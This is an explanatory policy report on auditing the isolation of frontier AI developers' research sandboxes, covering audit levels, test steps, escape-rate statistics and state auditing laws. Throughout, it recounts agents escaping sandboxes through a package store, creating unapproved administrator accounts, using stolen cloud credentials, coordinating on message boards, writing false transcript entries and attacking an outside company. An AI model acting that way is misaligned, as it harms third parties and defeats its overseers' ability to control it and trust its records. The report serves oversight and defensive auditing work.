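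OpenAI also says that assessors can receive source code and technical documentation when their evaluation needs it. An assessor reading this material might notice an open connection, but only by chance, since looking for one is not part of the job. A person who studies deception in language models also may not recognise a dangerous firewall rule.

According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, OpenAI has told the public that it trains frontier models without live internet access. An outside network engineer could check that claim with much simpler methods than those needed to judge a model's motives, but no agreement calls for such a check.

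This is partly because all four groups specialise in the behaviour of models. OpenAI may plan to have other specialists assess its infrastructure, since it calls these agreements a first phase and expects to work with a variety of third parties.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other developers had given METR access before the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. The assessment period ended on 16 March, five weeks before one of OpenAI's agents left the first known file in the package store. Yearly or one-off assessments can easily miss problems that arise after they end, however good the assessors are.

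Besides taking part in a shared pilot, Anthropic asked METR to look into the incidents at Irregular. In November, METR also published a report on how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. NPR notes that the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI. The report is evidence that outside access can produce findings of public interest, but it covered the pace of development, which doesn't show how good a laboratory's sandboxes are.

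Meta's basic arrangements for oversight were still incomplete in July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit assessment of AI companies' safety practices, recommended that Meta establish a way to audit its safety framework. Meta and Google have since promised some form of outside check by signing the White House accord.

### Who can order a repair?

The table compares the checkers at OpenAI, about which the most information is public, with the two government institutes. The entries for the hired firm describe how such work is usually done.

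| Checker | Subject | Access | Right to publish | Power to compel a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security and safety staff | Isolation, models and safeguards | Broad | OpenAI decides | Can stop runs and change systems, under the company's management |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Safety decisions brought to it | Through staff, plus Transluce's unredacted report | The board decides | Can delay a release |
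| CrowdStrike | OpenAI's main findings about July | Usually agreed with the client | Usually the client decides | None |
| METR and Redwood, incident investigation | Agents' behaviour | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Full report with redactions | None |
| METR and Redwood, embedded pilot | Monitoring | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary with redactions | None |
| Apollo Research and Transluce | Covert misbehaviour; quality of alignment tests | Selected models and data, with limits on contact with staff | Reports with redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | None, though Transluce can appeal to the board committee |
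| METR, November agreement | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's publication rules | None |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Will share findings as work proceeds | None |
| CAISI and AISI | Models and products | By voluntary agreement | Depends on the agreement | None under these agreements |

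Only OpenAI's own staff are assigned to test whether its isolation works. No outside group has confirmed the repairs the company made after July, even though two outside groups were in the building at the time. The escape on 20 September shows why outside confirmation matters.

The right-hand column is almost empty for outsiders. Public authorities have some power to compel, but California's subpoenas and the European Commission's requests are for information, not repairs. So far, the people who can demand information have not been able to read the code.

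Nobody in the table is also responsible for checking the outside testers. Assessors embedded at OpenAI wouldn't have found the open connections at Irregular, because the machines didn't belong to OpenAI.

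## What would an outside audit have to examine and test?

An outside audit of a research environment would have to establish which agents run there, what each of them can reach, and how quickly staff can stop them. Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan for auditing frontier developers in January 2026, but its principles are for whole companies, so an auditor would still need specific checks for the environment itself.

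### The January 2026 proposal

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work by an independent third party with deep, secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. Auditors verify specific claims, such as a claim that certain runs have no route to the internet, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against a standard. An isolation audit needs both, because a developer's description of its sandbox could be accurate even if the sandbox is weak.

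The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers and would gain from more demand for such work. These staff also know from experience where current assessments fall short.

The proposal would audit the company rather than a single model. An auditor can be right about one system and still give readers a false picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. OpenAI's July incident shows how this could happen. An auditor who examined only public products would have missed the internal research model that many of the agents ran on. An auditor who tested the sandbox's direct connection would have seen OpenAI's network controls block it, but could have overlooked the package store that let agents out. Findings can also become outdated if settings change after the auditor leaves.

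The auditor should look at internal models and unannounced training runs as well as products. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how the company allocates its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can help the auditor find undisclosed runs, because those runs still use processors.

Information security is one of the proposal's four risk categories, alongside deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It covers the theft of model weights or private data and the sabotage of AI systems. An agent that leaves its sandbox and attacks a third party fits better under unintended behaviour. Sandbox isolation could easily go untested if a security firm checks for theft and an AI evaluator studies the model's behaviour, but neither is assigned to test the sandbox. The proposal partly guards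 against this by making one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including any gaps between the specialists' work.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
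|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an online interface, and limited internal information about one system | Undisclosed systems, and differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
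| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

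They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

A level 1 auditor would learn almost nothing about isolation, because they mainly send questions to a model and never see the machines it trains on. A level 2 auditor visiting OpenAI in early July might have learned of the 27 June alert from incident records or interviews. But if the auditor's sample had left out the package store, they would have missed the way out of the isolated environment.

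To judge isolation, an auditor needs the level 3 right to look at anything, but only within one environment. Auditing one environment is much less work than auditing a whole company for years, so developers could probably allow it sooner. The auditor would have to state clearly that the findings cover only that environment, since readers can't infer from one cluster's isolation that the next cluster is also well isolated.

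The cost estimates may be too low for environments with thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models without examining the infrastructure.

### Four ways of checking

Reading documents is the easiest way to check an environment. Policies and diagrams show what the company intended, but the real system may differ. For instance, a document about OpenAI's package store could truthfully have described it as a way to keep sandboxes from contacting public software sites.

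An auditor can also read the configuration settings directly from the running systems. This would have revealed the store's outside connection and the credential that many workloads shared, but not that the store forwarded requests it should have refused, because that was a flaw in the software and not a setting.

Authorised security testing can find such flaws. People or AI agents attack the environment and try to combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. Their success depends on skill, time and computing power, so a stronger attacker might succeed where they fail. Outside testers would therefore need access to models about as capable as the ones the sandbox has to contain.

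Continuous monitoring software checks for changed settings and forbidden connections after the testers leave, and raises an alert when it finds them. It can miss anything its designers didn't anticipate, and an agent that gains enough control may be able to switch it off.

### A programme for one environment

Before the audit starts, the auditor and the developer should agree in writing what result would count as a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend this so that neither side can change the criteria after seeing the results. They also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they learn more. They say that if the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

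An audit of one cloud research environment could then follow seven steps.

| Step | Evidence the auditor needs | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads and services | A list of every run, model version and reachable service, compared with scheduler logs and cloud bills | Anything that appears in the logs or bills but not in the list |
| Network routes | Live network rules, a map of what each service can contact, and tests from inside a sandbox | A forbidden outside connection, an unapproved channel between runs, or a route with only one control on it |
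| Identities and credentials | Every credential a run can obtain, with its permissions and expiry date, and an approval for each administrator account | A credential that several runs share or that outlives its run, or an administrator account that nobody approved |
| Hosts | Software versions read from the machines, the dates of fixes, and the dates of runs | An agent running on a host with a serious published flaw, or a captured host that gives a way out of the cluster |
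| Logs | Two independent records of the same runs | An unexplained disagreement between them, or a log that a workload can alter |
| Shutdown | Timed drills, including one outside working hours | A drill that takes longer than the developer's own limit, or a copy of the agent that keeps running |
| Past alerts | Every alert in the period, with the decision that followed and the reasons for it | A run that continued after staff learned it had crossed a boundary, without a recorded decision by someone with authority |

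These criteria are stricter than those of an ordinary certificate because they treat the agent as a possible attacker.

### Finding every workload and route

A developer's inventory will leave out any system the developer has forgotten, so the auditor has to compare it with records from other sources. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to do this for models by checking the official list of models against training job logs. Cloud bills are another good source because the provider writes them.

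This comparison might have found the version of OpenAI's research model that stayed in use for six days after staff reported the shutdown complete. OpenAI's chronology also mentions a second copy of the package store, where agents exchanged messages on 17 June. An auditor who knew about only one store could have inspected the wrong one, and would at best have seen half of the problem.

To find indirect routes, the auditor follows each chain of services from a sandbox until it ends or leaves the environment. Testers can try the suspicious chains from an ordinary sandbox, using their own outside server as the destination to avoid putting anyone else at risk.

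The auditor should also look for routes between sandboxes. A tester can leave a harmless marked file during one run and search for it from another. Reading the list of permissions may not be enough. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents on July's main message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, which an auditor would probably have considered safe.

### Testing credentials and hosts

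On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, according to OpenAI's technical report. An auditor could have found any of these accounts that existed at the time of the audit by asking for the name of the person who had approved each administrator account, without attacking any system.

The auditor also has to examine the credentials that agents can collect from files and services during a run, as well as those the run receives at the start. On 9 July, the package store issued anonymous access tokens that lasted a year, far longer than an evaluation needs. If a credential expired when its run ended, an agent that found it later could do little with it.

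Comparing the dates of software fixes with the dates of runs can show only whether hosts were exposed to known flaws. To learn what could happen if a model used an unknown flaw to take over a host, the developer can give testers control of a host in a disposable copy of the environment and ask them to break out of the environment. If they succeed, the sandbox was the only barrier protecting outside systems.

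OpenAI has accepted this standard in principle, writing in its technical report that even if an agent compromises an entire cluster, there should be few if any paths out of it. A test that starts from an already compromised host is probably the most informative in the programme, because nobody has to guess how the agent would compromise it.

### Checking the records

An auditor can test the logs by running harmless commands in a sandbox and checking that they appear both in the agent's transcript and in a record kept outside the sandbox. The auditor can then compare the two records for a sample of real runs.

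If 7% of all transcripts contained false entries, roughly the share that Wijk and colleagues found, a random sample of 50 would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.93⁵⁰) of including at least one such transcript. The auditor could recognise it only by comparing it with the second record. The 7% figure comes from agents that used the message board, so ordinary runs may have a much lower rate and require a larger sample.

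Developers also have to keep their logs long enough to find past incidents. Anthropic was able to find its January incident about seven months later because it still had the transcripts. A developer that deletes its records after 90 days could lose the evidence before anyone looks for it.

### Timing a shutdown and rereading old alerts

A shutdown drill should measure time from the agent's first forbidden connection, not from the alert. Otherwise a company could take a week to notice an escape and still score well by stopping the agent soon after the alert. OpenAI's rules for severe alerts allow about an hour between detection and a pause, so an auditor could use the same limit for that part of the drill.

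In one drill, staff should leave the alert unanswered. OpenAI has said it is working on a system that ends an evaluation if staff don't respond, and this drill would show whether that system works. The failure of the automatic stop on 20 September is the kind of problem a drill can find before an emergency. After the drill, the auditor should use the inventory to check that no copy of the agent is still running.

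Old alerts can reveal problems that no technical test would find. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to warning signs that OpenAI missed despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. An auditor should take the alerts directly from the monitoring tools, because a list prepared by staff would contain mainly the alerts they considered important.

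The review should include attempts that the controls blocked. When OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection on 9 July, the agent had already taken over its host machine. That takeover should have been enough reason to stop the run. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where near misses often give early warning of an accident.

For this step, an auditor has to use judgment and talk to people as well as read records. An auditor who asked different teams at OpenAI the same questions could have noticed that only some teams knew about the agents' message board.

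### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor watches 300 agent runs and none of them escapes. This doesn't prove that the escape rate is zero. If each run escapes independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no escapes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

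A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

An upper bound of 1% is not very reassuring at the scale developers work at. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and an escape rate of 1% in a batch of 30,000 would mean 300 escapes. To lower the upper bound to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs without an escape.

If one run in 10,000 escapes, the environment has a 97% chance of passing the 300-run test. Over 30,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A developer could therefore pass the test honestly and then have an escape in its next large evaluation.

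All this assumes that the runs are independent, which they weren't in July. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose escaping requires two separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. An agent working alone then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. Among 300 agents that can't communicate, the chance that at least one escapes is about 3%.

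If the 300 agents share what they find, one agent can make the first discovery, another can make the second, and all of them can use the resulting way out. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so the chance that the group makes both is about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%. Sharing makes an escape very likely instead of unlikely, even though the agents are no more capable than before and the sandbox is the same.

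Sharing also reduces what an auditor can learn from a clean result. Suppose the 300 runs took place in ten batches of 30, and one agent's discovery would let its whole batch escape. The auditor then has ten independent observations instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

The real agents went further than this simple model. More than 50 joined July's main board within hours of its first message. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, so no number of tests on single agents would have predicted them.

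Auditors should confirm that runs are separate before relying on any escape rate. They should also choose hard tasks. According to OpenAI, its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. An agent might stay inside a sandbox for 300 runs on easy tasks with working tools, yet leave it when its tools fail.

Even a well-designed count of clean runs is fairly weak evidence of isolation. An auditor would usually learn more for the same money by giving testers a compromised host and seeing whether they can get out.

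### Why a yearly audit goes out of date

Engineers change a research environment constantly, and a small change can open a route that nobody intended. OpenAI's technical report attributes many accidental gaps to human error or to several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that each day's changes have a 0.5% chance of opening a serious gap. An environment with no serious gaps on the day of the audit would then have an 86% chance (0.995³⁰) of still having none after a month, and a 16% chance (0.995³⁶⁵) after a year.

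Gaps also stay open longer when audits are rare. If a gap opens at a random time between yearly audits, it will stay open for six months on average before the next audit. An automatic check every hour would reduce this to about 30 minutes for the gaps it can detect.

An audit can go out of date even if nobody changes the settings, because its findings depend on what attackers know how to do. If an auditor had visited OpenAI on 7 July, they could have written a favourable report that evening, since staff had just rebuilt the package store and agents' attempts to get out through it had failed the day before. Six minutes after midnight UTC, an agent reached the internet through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI had known about.

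Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. An auditor might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major training runs and incidents as they happen, and use automatic checks to monitor settings continuously. They also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For a sandbox, the conditions might cover the software on the hosts, the services within reach, and the strongest model the testers used. If the developer added a service or started running a more capable model, the finding would lapse until someone checked again.

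The simplest continuous check is to test the boundary at the start of every run. The platform could try to reach an outside address from the new sandbox and refuse to launch the agent if the attempt succeeds. This would probably have caught the open connections at Irregular, though not the route through OpenAI's package store, which required an undiscovered flaw. The checking software also has to run somewhere agents can't reach, even if they obtain credentials for the cloud control plane, as some did at OpenAI on 19 July.

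Serious incidents call for a longer inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. An infrastructure auditor would also need to determine which controls should have stopped the agents and whether those controls now work.

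### Checking without full disclosure

Developers worry that an auditor with broad access could leak their secrets. Some newer techniques let an outsider confirm particular facts without seeing everything.

Remote attestation provides signed evidence of what software a computer is running. The computer's hardware records a kind of fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a protected key. An auditor who has approved a version of the software can then check remotely whether the machine still runs it. In a research environment, this could confirm that hosts use the approved operating system and that a sandbox started with the approved settings.

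But attestation can't show that the approved software is secure. OpenAI's package store could have matched its developer's release exactly and still contained the flaws that agents exploited. A signature from one machine also doesn't show what other machines on the network will do. Attestation is most useful for keeping an earlier inspection valid for longer, because the auditor learns when someone has replaced the software that the testers examined.

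Confidential computing goes further by running a program in a secure enclave, an encrypted area of memory designed to be unreadable to the machine's owner. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used one to evaluate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code before the encrypted model and AVERI's encrypted questions entered the enclave. This let Google keep its model weights secret and let AVERI keep its questions secret and grade the answers itself.

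That pilot tested a model's answers, but an auditor could in principle use the same arrangement to run a checking program over all of a developer's network settings and receive only a list of any forbidden routes it found. The auditor would still depend on the developer to supply complete and genuine settings. Enclaves would be less attractive for the agents' own sandboxes, because encryption that hides a program from its host can also hide an agent from its monitoring software.

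The technology has practical limits too. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited. Current systems are also generally unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

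Other methods are less mature. A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing secret data, that a computer carried out a particular calculation. Producing such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, although researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. Auditors could instead repeat a sample of a model's calculations and compare the results, but the same model can give slightly different outputs each time. Researchers have built a prototype that deals with this problem.

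Sensors that measure a data centre's power use give only a rough picture of what is running there, but they don't rely on the developer's software. They might eventually help an auditor notice a large run that is missing from the inventory, though they couldn't show whether that run had a route to the internet.

For most of the seven steps, an auditor doesn't need this technology. Network rules, account lists and patch records are far smaller than a model's weights, and an engineer can read them on the developer's premises. The newer methods would be most useful between visits, when nobody from outside is there to check whether the settings have changed.

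## Who could do the auditing, and with what powers?

No organisation today has both the skill to test a frontier developer's research environment and a clear legal right to enter it. Most people who know how to attack a cloud cluster work for firms that need a client's permission. Officials can demand evidence, but they employ few engineers who could interpret it.

### How the candidates compare

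The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Legal power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms | Strong on networks and credentials, weaker on agents' behaviour | The developer is the client | Only what the contract gives | Large, but few have tested sandboxes against frontier agents |
| Accounting firms | Strong on records and sampling, weak on attacking systems | The developer pays, though a professional body can discipline them | Only what the contract gives | Very large |
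| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on agents, weaker on cloud infrastructure | Some take no fee, but they need the developer's goodwill | None | Small |
| Government institutes | Strong on testing models and some products | No money from developers, but exposed to politics | None under their voluntary agreements | Small |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Mostly legal | High | Can demand evidence, sue and seek penalties | Few engineers |
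| Insurers | They would have to hire it | They pay if an inspection misses something, but also want to sell policies | Only what the policy gives | Little past data for setting a price |
| Cloud providers | Best knowledge of their own platforms | The developer is a customer, and sometimes an investment | Can suspend a customer under the contract | Large |

An isolation audit probably needs several kinds of auditor. A security firm could trace the routes out of a sandbox while an accounting firm compared patch records with the dates of runs. An evaluator such as METR could choose the tasks most likely to make agents try to leave the sandbox.

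Non-profits are becoming better funded. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly for investigating incidents and evaluating monitoring systems. This makes it easier for METR to refuse fees, but it still needs an invitation to access the cloud environments.

The European Commission comes closest to combining skill with legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can request access to the model, including its source code. It is unclear whether these powers extend to the cluster where a developer tests a model it never intends to sell.

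Insurers have done this kind of work before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent its own engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. But boilers exploded often and visibly, so the company could learn which faults mattered. An insurer that only sent OpenAI a questionnaire in June 2026 would have been told, correctly, that the AI company's sandboxes had no direct internet access.

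### What a cloud provider can see and switch off

A cloud provider can usually see which machines a customer rents, which accounts change permissions, and how much traffic goes to which addresses. It can't normally see what a program inside a customer's virtual machine is doing, and customers don't want it to.

A cloud provider would have seen only weak clues in July. OpenAI's agents used valid credentials to create load balancers on 19 July, so the provider's records would have resembled an administrator's ordinary work. A package store that contacts outside addresses also looks normal, because it is meant to fetch software.

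A cloud provider could do more if the developer told it which clusters must stay offline. It could then block outside traffic with a control that the developer's own administrators can't remove, so an agent that stole an administrator's credentials couldn't remove it either. This would help against a compromise like the one on 19 July, but less against a route through a service that the developer had deliberately connected to the internet.

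Providers can also suspend an account or disconnect a machine, and their contracts commonly allow this when a customer's systems attack other people. But suspending a whole account could halt unrelated research and switch off the monitoring that staff need to understand what happened. A provider would also hesitate to cut off one of its largest customers over an ambiguous signal.

The conflict of interest is worse when the provider owns part of the developer. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that reported a serious fault could reduce the value of its stake in the developer as well as its own sales. Google also competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic has a reason not to let Google examine its research.

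Cloud providers are better suited to supplying evidence than to judging it. An auditor could check the developer's account against the provider's bills and logs, and the provider could add a second network lock without anyone having to trust its opinion. None of this works for a developer that owns its data centres, because no outside provider keeps a separate set of records.

### Illinois requires an audit from 2028

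Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

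The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 1 January 2028, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. It covers roughly the same developers as California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The auditor must be competent and have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, which would rule out Microsoft as OpenAI's auditor. The developer chooses the auditor without state approval and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the result.

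Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the materials on its premises. The Act doesn't expressly let auditors interview staff or test a running system, so a developer could argue that a live cluster is not "material".

The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material failure to comply, and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, although the developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why. An official may therefore be unable to tell whether an important finding about a network route is missing.

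The Act covers research environments only indirectly. Like SB 53, it requires the framework to cover the security of weights and catastrophic risks from internal use, but not sandbox isolation. Its definition of "catastrophic" risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well, but the Act sets the same high threshold of harm as California's law.

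The auditor would therefore check sandboxes mainly against the developer's own promises, which gives developers a reason to keep those promises vague. The audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations, but the statute limits it to one section, and the reporting duty is in another.

Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with access to internal documents, logs and staff would cost $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might cost no more than doing it properly. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a large developer than the fine.

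### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. McNerney's office calls it the first framework of its kind in the country.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating organisations to assess AI developers. The agency must consider an organisation's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, including for lapses in cybersecurity. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but they have some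 reason to. A court hearing a claim that a developer's AI caused harm can take an audit into account, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't audit their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job at the company for a year after the audit. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor can join the company soon after approving its controls.

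| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A competent third party without a financial tie to the developer | Organisations that the state designates | Anyone who registers and follows the rules; licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead |
| What must be audited | A large developer's compliance with its framework and related duties, every year | Nothing | Nothing, though audits of compliance with state law need a registered auditor |
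| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for designation | Details of the auditor and its methods, while the audit report goes to the company |
| Are research environments covered? | Only through what the framework promises | If a developer volunteers | If the controls are necessary for compliance with state law |

California will thus vet auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Illinois will require audits but won't have vetted the auditors, so a developer could choose a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit. AB 1405 also requires auditors to state what they didn't assess and where they lacked access. That statement might be the most revealing part of an isolation audit, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

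The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because objective standards for judging auditors don't exist yet, according to Citizen Portal, which publishes machine-written accounts of hearings. The Chamber has a point, since a register could make a poor auditor look respectable. California tries to limit this by publishing a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Waiting for finished standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn what belongs in a standard partly by doing audits. The programme also needs funding, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the agency's costs for an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

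### Three working models

#### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Its investigators can enter the site, examine records and issue subpoenas. They invite the manufacturer and the airline to help, because those companies know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions itself. A victim can't use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be candid.

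The board can't order repairs. Around 1970 it began urging railways to install automatic braking, but Congress didn't require it until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. The railways finished the work in 2020. Fatal airline crashes have become very rare in the United States, though the board shares the credit with regulators and manufacturers.

Air-crash investigators' legal right to evidence would transfer well to AI, and so would the role company engineers play in their investigations. Detecting incidents would be harder, because everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, whereas Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Aircraft also carry flight recorders, while AI agents may be able to tamper with records. METR argued in October 2026 that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure.

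The United States tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022. The board had no power to issue subpoenas, but in 2024 it still published a severe report on how hackers had read US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud, and called the intrusion preventable. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies. A review board for AI would need a legal right to evidence and some protection from being dissolved during an inquiry.

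#### Assessors for government cloud services

A company that wants to sell cloud services to US federal agencies normally needs approval under a programme called FedRAMP. The company hires an assessor, an accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent, and the government decides whether to grant approval. Assessors work from NIST's catalogue of security controls, and approved companies must keep reporting on their vulnerabilities.

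FedRAMP has had mixed results. It gave agencies a common standard and saved them from repeating one another's assessments. But the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found in 2019 that many agencies also used services without FedRAMP approval. Microsoft's cloud had approvals when the hackers got in, and the review board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine widely used services.

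The programme's accreditation of assessors and continuous reporting would suit isolation audits. The programme has leverage because companies that fail its assessment lose government sales. That leverage is harder to reproduce for research environments, which aren't sold, but the government could refuse to buy models from developers that don't pass an isolation audit.

#### Assessments ordered after security failures

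The Federal Trade Commission has long required companies that mishandled data to undergo outside assessments, usually every two years for 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. Its assessor, PwC, concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

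The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and tightened the order. The assessor now had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said, and the FTC had to approve the choice of assessor. Both requirements would make sense for isolation audits from the start, because an assessor who accepted a manager's statement that a sandbox was offline could make the same mistake as PwC.

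Such orders follow a failure and bind only one company. A court could attach a similar condition to a settlement in California's case against OpenAI, and OpenAI would then face an infrastructure audit years before any general law required one.

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July 2026, METR called for developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 such incidents at the major developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

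The investigators could run every model involved and see whether it misbehaved again in similar situations. They would have complete transcripts, and could interview staff and use software to search the training data for earlier examples. For a deeper inquiry, developers could remove parts of the training data, retrain the model, and check how its behaviour changed, although this would be expensive for a large model.

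METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI the day after METR published this list, and OpenAI granted only some of it. The investigators couldn't, for example, run the internal model behind much of the attack.

METR would probably receive some of the work it recommends, so it has a stake in its proposal. The proposal also reflects METR's expertise, since it concentrates on why a model misbehaved and doesn't list access to network rules or cloud accounts. Investigating an escape would require infrastructure specialists on the same team, because retraining the model doesn't close the route it used.

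Somebody also has to decide which incidents are serious enough to trigger an audit. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, observes that US lawmakers lack an answer for serious testing incidents that don't threaten an imminent catastrophe. A better trigger than a death count would be any case in which a developer's agent enters an outsider's systems without permission. That would include the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by models that Irregular was testing, and victims could recognise such a case without knowing anything about the model.

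### Who should pay?

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that reports too many problems. Illinois forbids making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but an auditor could still soften its findings to get its contract renewed.

There is good evidence that a different arrangement helps. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with factories that had to hire pollution auditors. In the ordinary system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

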